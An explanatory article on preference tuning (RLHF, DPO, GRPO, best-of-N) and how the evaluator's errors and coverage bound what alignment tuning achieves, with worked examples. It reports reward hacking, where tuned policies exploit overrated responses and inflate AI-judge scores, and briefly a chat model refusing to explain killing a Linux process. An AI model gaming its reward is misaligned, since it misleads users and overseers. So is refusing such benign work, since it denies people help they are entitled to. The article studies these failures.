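# How the preference evaluator limits what alignment tuning can achieve

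## How preference tuning works and where the evaluator enters

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model toward the responses people want. Before this stage, the model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then learns from worked examples to answer a request instead of just continuing it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first version of ChatGPT.

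Developers use preference tuning when they cannot write down a rule for a good answer. An equation has a correct solution and a program either passes its tests or fails them, but no such check exists for a kind tone or a clear explanation. People can still choose between two examples. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that judging is much easier than writing, so someone who could not produce a good answer can often recognise one. Developers therefore collect judgements of responses and train the model toward the preferred ones. The evaluator is whatever supplies those judgements, which may be a paid annotator, a scoring model trained on annotators' choices, another language model or a few lines of code. Tuning conveys people's preferences to the model only through the evaluator, so the evaluator's quality may limit the result regardless of the tuning algorithm.

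### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and reinforcement learning calls this distribution the policy. Preference tuning starts by sampling a few responses from the policy. One might bluntly tell the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while another might acknowledge the stress and suggest one quick run-through.

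An evaluator then judges the candidates. Suppose the evaluator is an annotator who sees both replies side by side and marks the warmer one as better. The form of the question varies. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, the public comparison site Arena allows ties, and some products ask only for a thumbs up or down. Lambert reports that almost every team then drops the finer gradations for training and keeps only a pair of responses, one chosen and one rejected.

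To turn pairs like this one into a signal an optimiser can use, developers either fit a scoring model to many thousands of them or train the policy on them directly. Either way, the last step updates the policy's parameters so that replies like the warmer one become more probable for this prompt and similar ones. Many methods then sample new replies from the updated policy and repeat the process. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build the data for this loop, Song (2026) calls the stages before the update response synthesis, preference evaluation and preference instantiation.

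The recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, became the standard one. According to Lambert, its developers used 33,000 prompts to train the scoring model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs to compare.

### The objective and its solution

The update has two aims that pull against each other: raise the reward, and stay close to the model as it was before tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective, which in the notation used here reads:

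maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, and r(x, y) the reward that the evaluator assigns. The reference policy π_ref is normally the instruction-tuned model that tuning starts from. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far π has moved from π_ref; it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. The constant λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

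This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/λ), then divides by the sum of these products, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of π is π*.

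Suppose the model could give the nervous speaker only three replies: the blunt one with probability 0.5, a generic list of tips with 0.3 and the warm one with 0.2. The evaluator gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and λ is 1. The multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn the three probabilities into weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the divergence is 0.32 nats, so the objective is 1.03. Leaving the model unchanged would give an objective of 0.70. Always giving the warm reply would raise the average reward to 2 but the divergence to 1.61 nats, for an objective of only 0.39.

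A smaller λ makes the tuned policy follow the evaluator more closely. The warm reply gets 80 per cent of the probability at λ = 0.5 but only 26 per cent at λ = 5, barely more than before tuning. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the tuned policy does too, however high the reward. The formula describes the target that practical algorithms try to reach. Nobody applies it directly to a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

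### True, proxy and gold reward

The formula works for any r, but the result depends heavily on which r is used. Song writes the objective with an oracle reward, the true reward that reflects what people really prefer. No one observes this reward, and Rafailov and colleagues treat it as a hidden quantity that generates the annotators' choices. The optimiser instead receives a proxy reward, which is the evaluator's estimate of the true one and includes the evaluator's errors.

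Studying how the proxy reward diverges from the true reward requires a way to measure the true reward, and collecting enough fresh human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead froze a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then tune a policy against a proxy and measure its gold score at any point.

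The set-up makes measurement easy, but the gold model is an imperfect substitute for human annotators. It always marked the response it scored higher as the better one, whereas human annotators hesitate, disagree and change their minds. It was also trained on human labels itself, so a policy may earn a high gold reward without producing responses that people prefer.

### From comparisons to a reward model

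A comparison contains no number, so turning comparisons into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(κ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Choices become more predictable as the gap in reward between two responses grows. The constant κ sets how sensitive choices are to that gap. When κ = 1, the response with the higher reward is chosen 73 per cent of the time if it leads by one point and 88 per cent if it leads by two, while responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. Doubling κ raises the figure for a one-point lead to 88 per cent.

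To fit a reward model, developers usually start from a copy of the instruction-tuned language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score. They run the chosen and rejected responses through the model and use the two scores to compute the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, which is equivalent to looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Lambert notes that training commonly makes only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

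Researchers often use β for either the KL weight λ or the choice sensitivity κ. Rafailov and colleagues use β for λ and leave κ out, which is the same as setting it to 1. Gao and colleagues use β for a coefficient in the curves they fit to their results. A β of 0.1 may therefore mean a weak penalty on drift in one paper and, in another, an annotator who chooses almost at random between responses whose scores differ by one point.

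### Three ways to update the policy

In classic RLHF, a reward model scores responses in place of the annotators, because the policy keeps writing new responses that no annotator has seen. The policy writes a response to a training prompt, the reward model scores the whole response, and a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the probabilities needed for the KL penalty. The optimiser then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that did better than expected and lowers it for those in responses that did worse. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another network, the value function, to estimate the expected score, and limits the size of each step to keep training stable. The best-of-N method uses the reward model without training the policy, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

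Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution above can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting loss compares how far the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference policy, with how far it has raised that of the rejected one. In the worked example, the logarithm of 0.53/0.2 minus that of 0.18/0.5 is about 2, which matches the gap in reward between the warm reply and the blunt one. Developers can therefore train on a fixed set of labelled pairs without sampling new responses. DPO did as well as PPO or better in tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion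 parameters. Lambert, drawing on several more years of practice, finds that reinforcement learning has nonetheless continued to do better. DPO still depends on the evaluator, because the evaluator's choices are its training data.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the reward signal but drops the value function. In that paper, the policy wrote a group of 64 responses to each mathematics question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that response. For example, if one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one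 gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no direction for the update. *RePO* (2025) observes that this happens most with questions that are very easy or very hard for the current policy.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes these algorithms in a common form. Each update takes the direction in parameter space that makes a given response more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the coefficient is always 1. PPO and GRPO compute it from the reward. In DPO, the preference label determines its sign, and its size is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair contrary to the label. The evaluator's judgment affects the model's parameters through this coefficient.

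### Evaluators now in use

Early RLHF relied on human annotators, but recent work has shifted much of the judging to machines. Song attributes this to the cost and variability of human labels, and cites findings that annotators often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks. The common replacement is an AI judge, a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, and returns a score or a choice. Some developers combine the judgments of several different models. Others use the policy itself to judge its own responses.

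*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) sorts reward models by how they deliver a judgement. A discriminative model outputs a number, like the Bradley–Terry model described above. A generative model, such as an AI judge, writes its verdict as text. In DPO, the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Lambert notes that generative reward models still tend to trail conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. Evaluators also differ in how much of a response they assess. An outcome reward model estimates whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A process reward model can catch faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer, but Zhong and colleagues report that human step labels are expensive and automatically produced ones may be poor.

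When a task has a checkable answer, code can judge the responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of GRPO in which the reward is 1 if the response is equivalent to a stored answer and 0 if it isn't. Checking responses with code can also produce preference pairs. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lower case only, and a short program can pick out the reply that obeys.

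Developers often use several of these evaluators to train a single model. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests. In some 2026 recipes, developers train a set of specialist models, with extensive reinforcement learning for each domain, and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

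## The argument that the evaluator bounds the result

In the pipeline described above, a tuning algorithm learns what people want from the evaluator's judgements. Those judgements leave out some of what people care about and get some of the rest wrong. No algorithm can recover a preference that the judgements never recorded, or tell a mistaken score from a correct one using the scores alone. So the evaluator limits how much tuning can increase the true reward, however good the algorithm is.

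The opening premise needs qualifying because the evaluator isn't the only source of information about people. The reference policy already reflects a good deal about human preferences, since it learned from text that people wrote. Developers can also inspect a tuned model before release and discard a run that went badly. The argument is therefore about what tuning adds to the reference policy when the evaluator's judgements are its only guide.

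The word "bound" is also used for both a lower and an upper limit on loss. If the evaluator's signals omit something, no algorithm can keep the loss below a certain minimum in every case. The loss that optimising the evaluator's scores can cause has a maximum if the errors in those scores are limited in size.

### Missing information

The policy could give the user who is panicking about a presentation either the warm reply or the blunt one. If the evaluator is a spelling checker, both get full marks because neither contains a spelling mistake.

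Suppose the true reward gives the warm reply either 1 point more or 1 point less than the blunt reply. The spelling checker gives the same scores in both cases, so an algorithm that learns from them arrives at the same policy. If that policy gives the warm reply with probability p, it loses on average 1 − p points when people prefer warmth and p points when they prefer bluntness. The two losses add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. A policy that gives each reply half the time loses 0.5 in both cases, and no policy has a better worst case.

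A million more spelling checks would not help determine which of the two candidate rewards is the true one. A million labels from an evaluator that answers partly at random would not help either, if its answers follow the same distribution under both rewards.

This is a worst-case result. A developer who is 90 per cent sure that people prefer warmth can make the policy always give the warm reply, with an expected loss of only 0.1. But the developer would need a source other than the spelling checker for that confidence.

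Most evaluators convey something about what people want, though less than everything. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, extends the argument to this case by treating human feedback as a communication channel with limited capacity. A person's values first become a judgement and the judgement then becomes a label, and information can drop out at either step. Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, each calling for a different action, and a wrong action costs 1. If the feedback carries at most C bits about which one it is, then

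expected loss ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With 1,024 possible aims, log₂ M is 10, so feedback that carries 4 bits of information leaves an expected loss of at least 0.5 with any algorithm. When there are only two possible aims, the formula gives a minimum loss of zero even if the feedback carries no information, so the direct calculation with the two replies gives a stronger bound.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot get below the minimum. This conclusion assumes that C is fixed. If a developer could ask the same person several independent questions about the same aim, the combined answers might carry more information than any single answer, and the minimum would fall. The minimum does not change when every new label omits the same thing, as the spelling checker's labels do.

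### Error

Suppose instead that the evaluator scores everything that matters but gets the scores slightly wrong. Call the true reward r and the proxy reward r̂, and assume that they never differ by more than ε on any response. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average proxy reward and π* the policy with the highest average true reward. Then:

E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π̂[r̂] − ε

E_π̂[r̂] − ε ≥ E_π*[r̂] − ε

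E_π*[r̂] − ε ≥ E_π*[r] − 2ε

The first and last lines use the limit on the proxy's error. The middle line holds because no policy has a higher average proxy reward than π̂. Together they show that optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε of true reward. The proof also works when both objectives include the same KL penalty, although the 2ε bound then applies to the true reward minus the penalty.

A loss of 2ε can occur. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses have true rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. The proxy may score the better response 0.1 too low and the worse one 0.1 too high, so that both get 0.6. An optimiser that then picks the worse response loses 0.2 in true reward, which is 2ε.

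The bound allows for an inaccurate evaluator that causes no loss. A proxy that scored every response 10 points too high would have an ε of 10 and would still lead to exactly the right policy, because only differences between scores affect the choice.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives a related result for verifiers, the automatic or learned checks that decide whether an agent succeeded. It assumes that the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier is within a fixed KL divergence of the true distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality then limits the gap between the average rewards under the two distributions to the square root of half that divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. The paper calls this result a "floor", but it is an upper limit on the gap, like the 2ε bound. Its assumption is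 easier to satisfy than the one behind the 2ε bound because the verifier can be badly wrong about an outcome that is rare enough, but tuning can make that outcome common.

### Why average accuracy gives no guarantee

The 2ε bound requires the proxy to be close to the true reward on every response. Developers cannot check every response, so they usually measure how often a reward model agrees with people on a sample of pairs. Even when that agreement is high, optimizing the reward model can still lead to the worst possible choice.

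Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses whose true rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The evaluator scores every response perfectly except the worst, which has a true reward of 0 but gets the highest score, 1.01. The evaluator misorders only the 999 pairs that include this response, so it orders 99.8 per cent of the 499,500 pairs correctly. Its average error is about 0.001. Yet an optimiser that finds the highest score always picks the worst response. The largest error is 1.01, so the 2ε bound allows a loss of 2.02, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

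The harm from the error depends on how hard the optimiser searches. With best-of-16 sampling from a policy that gives every response the same probability, the chance of drawing the worst response is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent. The other 98.4 per cent of the time, the evaluator picks the best of the 16. The average true reward is about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for a single random draw. With best-of-1,000, the chance of drawing the worst response rises to 63 per cent, and the average true reward falls to about 0.37.

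Weakening the KL penalty has the same effect. With the same uniform starting policy, the optimal tuned policy gives the worst response about 1 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, 21 per cent of the time when λ is 0.01, and nearly all of the time when λ is 0.001. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a general version of this relationship, in which the true reward after tuning moves further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and as the KL penalty shrinks.

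Averages can mislead in the same way even when no evaluator scores responses. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to drive by imitating people. The model can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately, even as it responds less safely to rare hazards.

The example of 1,000 responses is invented, and a real evaluator's errors need not fall where they do so much harm. If the evaluator had instead rated one mediocre response slightly too high, full optimisation would have lost nothing. Pairwise accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so a developer could not tell them apart from that figure alone.

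### How strongly researchers make the claim

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argued that RLHF would not deliver its potential benefits unless researchers solved a problem it called objective mismatch. This means that a reward model that matches recorded preferences well may be a poor target for tuning, and a policy that earns high scores from it may still do badly on benchmarks or with users. The symptoms it cited were a Llama 2 chat model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process and the "cases of laziness" that OpenAI admitted in a version of ChatGPT.

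The paper is a position paper without experiments of its own, and despite its title it doesn't calculate a ceiling. Its most relevant number is the accuracy of reward models on preference data held back from training, which is 60 to 75 per cent at most in practice. This accuracy doesn't directly measure the gap between proxy and true reward, because some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent human labels. Lambert and Calandra call for research into how high the accuracy could go on different kinds of preference data.

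They thought DPO would remove one source of mismatch but leave the problem of choosing preference data. They also granted that, given the success of ChatGPT, RLHF's existing objective was effective enough to be worth heavy investment. Lambert still uses the idea in his course, where he calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

Song makes a stronger claim in his 2026 survey, where one of the six design principles is that "Evaluation Fidelity Sets the Upper Bound". He says that the evaluator's calibration and consistency determine the quality of alignment, and that improving the judge often yields larger gains than changing the objective. If true, this would help developers decide what to work on.

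The survey offers little evidence for the comparison. The principle appears in a summary table with no citation, number or experiment to support the word "often". Elsewhere, Song cites work showing that AI judges favour responses from their own model family, longer responses and whichever response comes first. He also cites several methods for correcting these biases or averaging them out. This work is good evidence that judges make mistakes worth fixing, but it doesn't show that fixing them helps more than switching from, say, DPO to another loss. A direct test would start from the same model, prompts and candidate responses, vary the judge and the objective separately, and measure the results with an evaluator not used in training.

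Song's other principles also make the evaluator seem less special. He writes that the candidate responses bound the quality of the preference signal however sophisticated the judge is, and his last piece of practical advice is to design all the stages together. The survey as a whole supports calling the evaluator one of several limits more than it supports the wording in the table.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, offers a theorem. Suppose that feedback is biased on a fraction α of prompts, and that two possible true rewards differ only on those prompts. There, a label favours one response with probability ½ + b under one true reward and ½ − b under the other. Labels for all other prompts are coin tosses. Let γ be the average reward that the learner loses by choosing the policy suited to the wrong one of the two rewards. After n labels, any learner's expected loss under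 at least one of them is no less than

(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · d), where d = 4b · atanh(2b)

The quantity d measures how much a label on an affected prompt helps to tell the two rewards apart. If the bias affects 5 per cent of prompts and b is 0.1, d is about 0.08. The minimum loss is then 0.17γ after 100 labels, 0.004γ after 1,000, and effectively zero after 10,000.

In this theorem the guaranteed gap disappears as labels accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". The formula describes how many labels it takes to shrink that gap, and the number is high when the affected prompts are rare or the bias is slight. Gaikwad also shows that if the learner could recognise the affected prompts, it could reduce its expected loss to any target above zero. With the same numbers, reducing the loss to a hundredth of γ would take about 4,600 prompts.

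A problem in the set-up changes what the theorem means. Gaikwad defines the label rule by the probability of favouring the response that is truly better, which with b at 0.1 is 60 per cent under one reward and 40 per cent under the other. Suppose there are two responses, and A is better under the first reward while B is better under the second. Under the first reward, labels favour A 60 per cent of the time. Under the second, they favour B 40 per cent of the time, so they also favour A 60 per cent of the time. The labels are statistically identical, so, as with the spelling checker, at least one of the learner's losses stays at γ/2 or more however many labels it collects. The proof assumes that the labels differ. Under the definition as written, the theorem's minimum is still valid but far too low, and recognising the affected prompts does not provide the promised escape.

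Even on the reading that the proof uses, the result covers only independently drawn prompts, a finite set of responses and a bias of constant size. Gaikwad describes the paper as a working paper open to revision. The paper describes simulations but has only placeholders for the figures.

### Rival limits

Tuning could fall short even with a perfect evaluator. Song notes that a ground-truth evaluator gives no useful signal when the candidate responses are all alike. An accurate evaluator may also provide little signal for the optimiser if its scores barely vary. The base model sets another limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that the largest possible gain in a given reward, for a given λ, can be computed from the base model before tuning begins. Conversely, a tuned model can sometimes outperform the evaluator that trained it, because random errors in individual judgements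 partly cancel out.

The optimiser is the remaining possible cause, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests whether it or the evaluator is responsible. The experiments used DPO to tune models against an AI judge that had no reference answer, and the judge's scores became inflated. A control run with an oracle reward showed that the inflation came from the judge rather than from DPO. The main experiments used a Qwen3 model as the policy on grade-school mathematics. The results replicated fully on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and partially on a smaller Llama model. This is direct evidence that an evaluator can cause a failure, at least on tasks where the right answer is known. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that scores rise while quality eventually falls across different tuning methods and model sizes.

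The choice of optimiser still makes a large difference for a given evaluator. With the 1,000 responses, full optimisation earns a true reward of 0, while best-of-16 earns about 0.93 from the same scores. If all the scores were correct, full optimisation would earn 1 and best-of-16 about 0.94, so best-of-16 gives up about 0.06 in that case in exchange for protection against scoring errors. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the evaluator is to have made a serious mistake near the top of its range. The developer has to find that out from fresh human judgements or some other source, because the scores would look the same whether or not the evaluator had made such a mistake.

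## Coverage: what the evaluator never judges or cannot see

Responses that were rare when developers collected the evaluator's training data can become common during tuning. The evaluator then has to score them often, despite having little training data about them. More labels of the same kind may not help, because the policy may never produce the response people would have preferred, or the evaluator may be unable to detect what makes one response better than another.

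### Responses missing from the data

Researchers describe how well the data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient. In its simplest form, this is the largest ratio between the tuned policy's probability for a response and that response's probability in the data:

C_max = max over y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here μ is the distribution of responses that the evaluator learned from. Suppose a response has probability 0.2 under the tuned policy and 0.001 under μ. The ratio is 200, and the coefficient is also 200 if no other response has a higher ratio. A sample of 1,000 responses from μ would contain this response about once on average, and 37 per cent of such samples would not contain it.

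If a response has probability 0.001 in the data and 0.2 under the tuned policy, and the evaluator overrates it by 1 point but scores everything else correctly, the evaluator's average error is 0.001 on the data and 0.2 on the policy's responses. In general, the average error after tuning is at most C_max times the average error on the data, where C_max is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. If the policy gives a response that has zero probability in the data, C_max is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

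An evaluator may still score an unfamiliar response accurately if it resembles familiar ones. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) therefore uses a coefficient that compares squared errors instead of probabilities. Suppose reward is linear in warmth, and the evaluator is unsure only of the slope. Half the replies in the data have a warmth of −1 and half have 1, while the ideal policy always gives a reply with a warmth of 3. Any mistake about the slope causes an error three times as large at 3 as at −1 or 1, so the squared error is nine times as large and the coefficient is 9. C_max is infinite in this example because the data contains no replies with a warmth of 3. In the paper's guarantees, a coefficient nine times as large requires nine times as many comparisons.

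This calculation depends on the straight line. If people find a reply with a warmth of 3 cloying, the data would not show it.

### Pessimism about thin evidence

Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which gives each response a single best estimate and ignores how much evidence supports it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a policy trained on these estimates can do badly however many comparisons developers collect. The proof uses four responses that differ in two features. The features could be jargon, which lowers the true reward by 1, and a worked example, which raises it by 0.1.

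| Reply | Jargon | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B. Both contain jargon, so these comparisons give information only about the value of the worked example. The remaining comparison is between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1, the annotator prefers B, the reply with jargon, 27 per cent of the time. When that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate assigns jargon a positive value and the policy picks A or B, which scores at least 1 point less than D. Another million comparisons of A and B would not correct this mistake. By the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

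Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic alternative works out the range of rewards consistent with the data and judges each response by the lowest value in that range. A single comparison gives little information about jargon, so A and B might be much worse than C. D differs from C only in having a worked example, a feature the data cover well. With enough comparisons, the pessimistic policy picks D, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

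The result also depends on the baseline, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The proof uses C as the baseline, but Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the features that appear most often in the data, which in this example would make B the baseline. Compared with B, reply A adds a well-tested worked example, while C and D remove the jargon, a change the data barely cover. The pessimistic policy would then pick A and lose a full point. Pessimism keeps a policy near what the data cover, so it helps only if the data cover good replies.

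Choosing better comparisons addresses the problem more directly. If annotators compared B with C nine times instead of once, the chance that most comparisons would favour B would fall from 27 per cent to about 7 per cent. Zhu and colleagues propose finding such pairs by asking annotators to compare the pair whose difference in features is least covered by past comparisons.

### Coverage and best-of-N

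Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how coverage limits a policy that chooses among sampled responses using an imperfect reward model. They replace the largest ratio with an average, weighted by how often the policy being assessed gives each response:

C_avg = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

When the new policy gives a response probability 0.2 and the reference policy gives it 0.001, C_avg is about 41, provided the relative probabilities of all other responses stay the same. If e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy, the average error under the new policy is at most √C_avg · e. With a 1-point error on that response and no error on the others, e is about 0.032 and the limit is 0.20, almost exactly the actual average error.

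The paper also proves a minimum loss. For any algorithm and any C_avg of 16 or more that the reference policy allows, there is a case in which the algorithm loses at least ¼ · √C_avg · e against a policy with that coverage. If C_avg is 100 and e is 0.02, the algorithm loses at least 0.05 in that case, even with unlimited computing power. Unlike the 2ε bound, this result does not require a limit on the error for every response. Poor coverage multiplies the effect of evaluator error, so the same reward model may be accurate enough for a small change to the policy but not for a large one.

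As the example of 1,000 responses showed, a larger N makes best-of-N more likely to draw good responses, but also rare ones that the evaluator overrates. When rewards run from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is C_avg/N + √N · e, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. If C_avg is 10 and e is 0.01, the bound is 0.20 for N = 100, 0.33 for N = 1,000 and 1.00 for N = 10,000. The last value guarantees nothing, because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. The paper constructs cases in which the loss does grow this way. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss falls only in proportion to e^(2/3), so reducing the evaluator's error by a factor of 1,000 reduces that loss by a factor of 100.

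Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic way to choose among the samples. They replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which equals (C_avg − 1)/2 and so increases as coverage gets worse. When a response has probability 0.2 under the tuned model and 0.001 under the reference model, the KL divergence is 0.88 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 19.8. If the reference probability were 0.00001, the KL divergence would only double, to 1.8 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 2,000. A KL penalty is therefore a weak defence against responses that almost never appear in the evaluator's training data.

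The comparison of the two methods used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 candidates per question. On grade-school mathematics with a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the untuned policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 per cent. Changing the reward model thus moved the best-of-N result by almost 19 points, while changing the selection method moved the result by at most 6.5 points on these questions.

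This comparison supports the view that the evaluator matters more than the algorithm, at least for choosing among samples from a fixed model. It even slightly favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues report that method's results at its best penalty strength. Many of the differences between the two methods across the paper's tasks are still too small to be statistically significant.

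### Candidates that leave nothing to learn

In best-of-N and many tuning methods, the evaluator judges only what the policy produces. If the policy gives the warm reply to the nervous speaker 0.2 per cent of the time, that reply appears in less than 1 per cent of groups of four candidates and 12 per cent of groups of 64. In the other groups, the evaluator cannot score the warm reply, even if it would have ranked it best. One of Song's design principles is therefore "Coverage Precedes Optimization", meaning that developers should sample varied responses before they worry about the training objective.

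Song points out that even a perfect evaluator gives no useful signal when candidates are nearly identical. In the simplest case, the chosen and rejected texts match word for word, and DPO's updates for the two cancel. If the candidates are paraphrases of equal quality, a perfect evaluator scores them equally, so every GRPO advantage is zero.

A slightly noisy evaluator can be worse than one that gives no signal. Suppose it scores four equally good paraphrases 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the paraphrases get the same advantages as one right answer and three wrong ones would. The policy is then trained toward an accident of wording as strongly as toward a correct answer.

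Candidates can also differ so much that a correct label hardly changes the policy. Song gives the example of a perfect response paired with nonsense. If the policy already favours the better response by 5 points of DPO's implicit reward, the coefficient on the update is 0.007, compared with 0.5 when it favours neither.

Some of the methods in Song's survey widen the range of candidates. One asks the model to write several plausible responses along with their likelihoods, and another keeps good responses that are rare. Developers can also take responses from a stronger model, but this trains the policy on text it is unlikely to write itself. Song warns that an evaluator becomes less reliable on responses unlike those used to calibrate it. This applies to all of these methods, so more varied candidates may need a new round of labels.

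### Whether tuning can go beyond the base model

More sampling helps only if the model can already produce a good response. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi write in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) that how tuning improves a model is "a topic of lively debate", but they see a growing consensus that it reinforces capabilities acquired in pretraining rather than creating new ones.

There is good evidence that tuning can bring out abilities a base model already has. Training a model on examples of reasoning still works when the reasoning is noisy and wrong, so the examples can't be helping only by teaching correct steps. Reinforcement learning on a single training example also works well, although one example seems to hold too little information to teach a new skill. Finally, base models show reasoning behaviours before tuning. This evidence doesn't rule out that longer training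 on more varied problems adds new abilities.

Zhao and colleagues formalize the consensus view. In their model, pretraining supplies a fixed set of "circuits", each of which turns a prompt into a response, and tuning changes only which circuit handles which prompt. Even with a perfect evaluator, tuning can do no better than the best assignment of prompts to circuits. Pretraining therefore limits what tuning can achieve, and the evaluator affects how close tuning gets to that limit.

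An obvious test of the claim is to compare one answer from the tuned model with many from the base model. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps and the base model gets each right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If tuning raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the tuned model solves the problem 60 per cent of the time. The base model does about as well with 1,000 attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, so tuning seems to have added only efficiency.

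With 40 steps, the same tuned model succeeds 13 per cent of the time, while the base model would need about a trillion attempts, on average, to succeed once. A researcher who measures single steps would say that tuning reinforced an existing skill, while one who measures solved problems would say that it created a new ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a capability, and an experiment can appear to support either answer depending on how many samples are drawn from the base model.

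The tuning objective itself allows a policy to adopt a very rare response. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and all others earn equal rewards, its reward must be 13.8λ higher than theirs for it to reach a probability of one half, or about 1.4 points higher when λ is 0.1. The response is hard to find in practice, since only about one in 15,600 groups of 64 samples would contain it. A better evaluator can't help with the other groups, so on problems like this one, sampling limits tuning before the evaluator does.

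### Qualities that the evaluator leaves out

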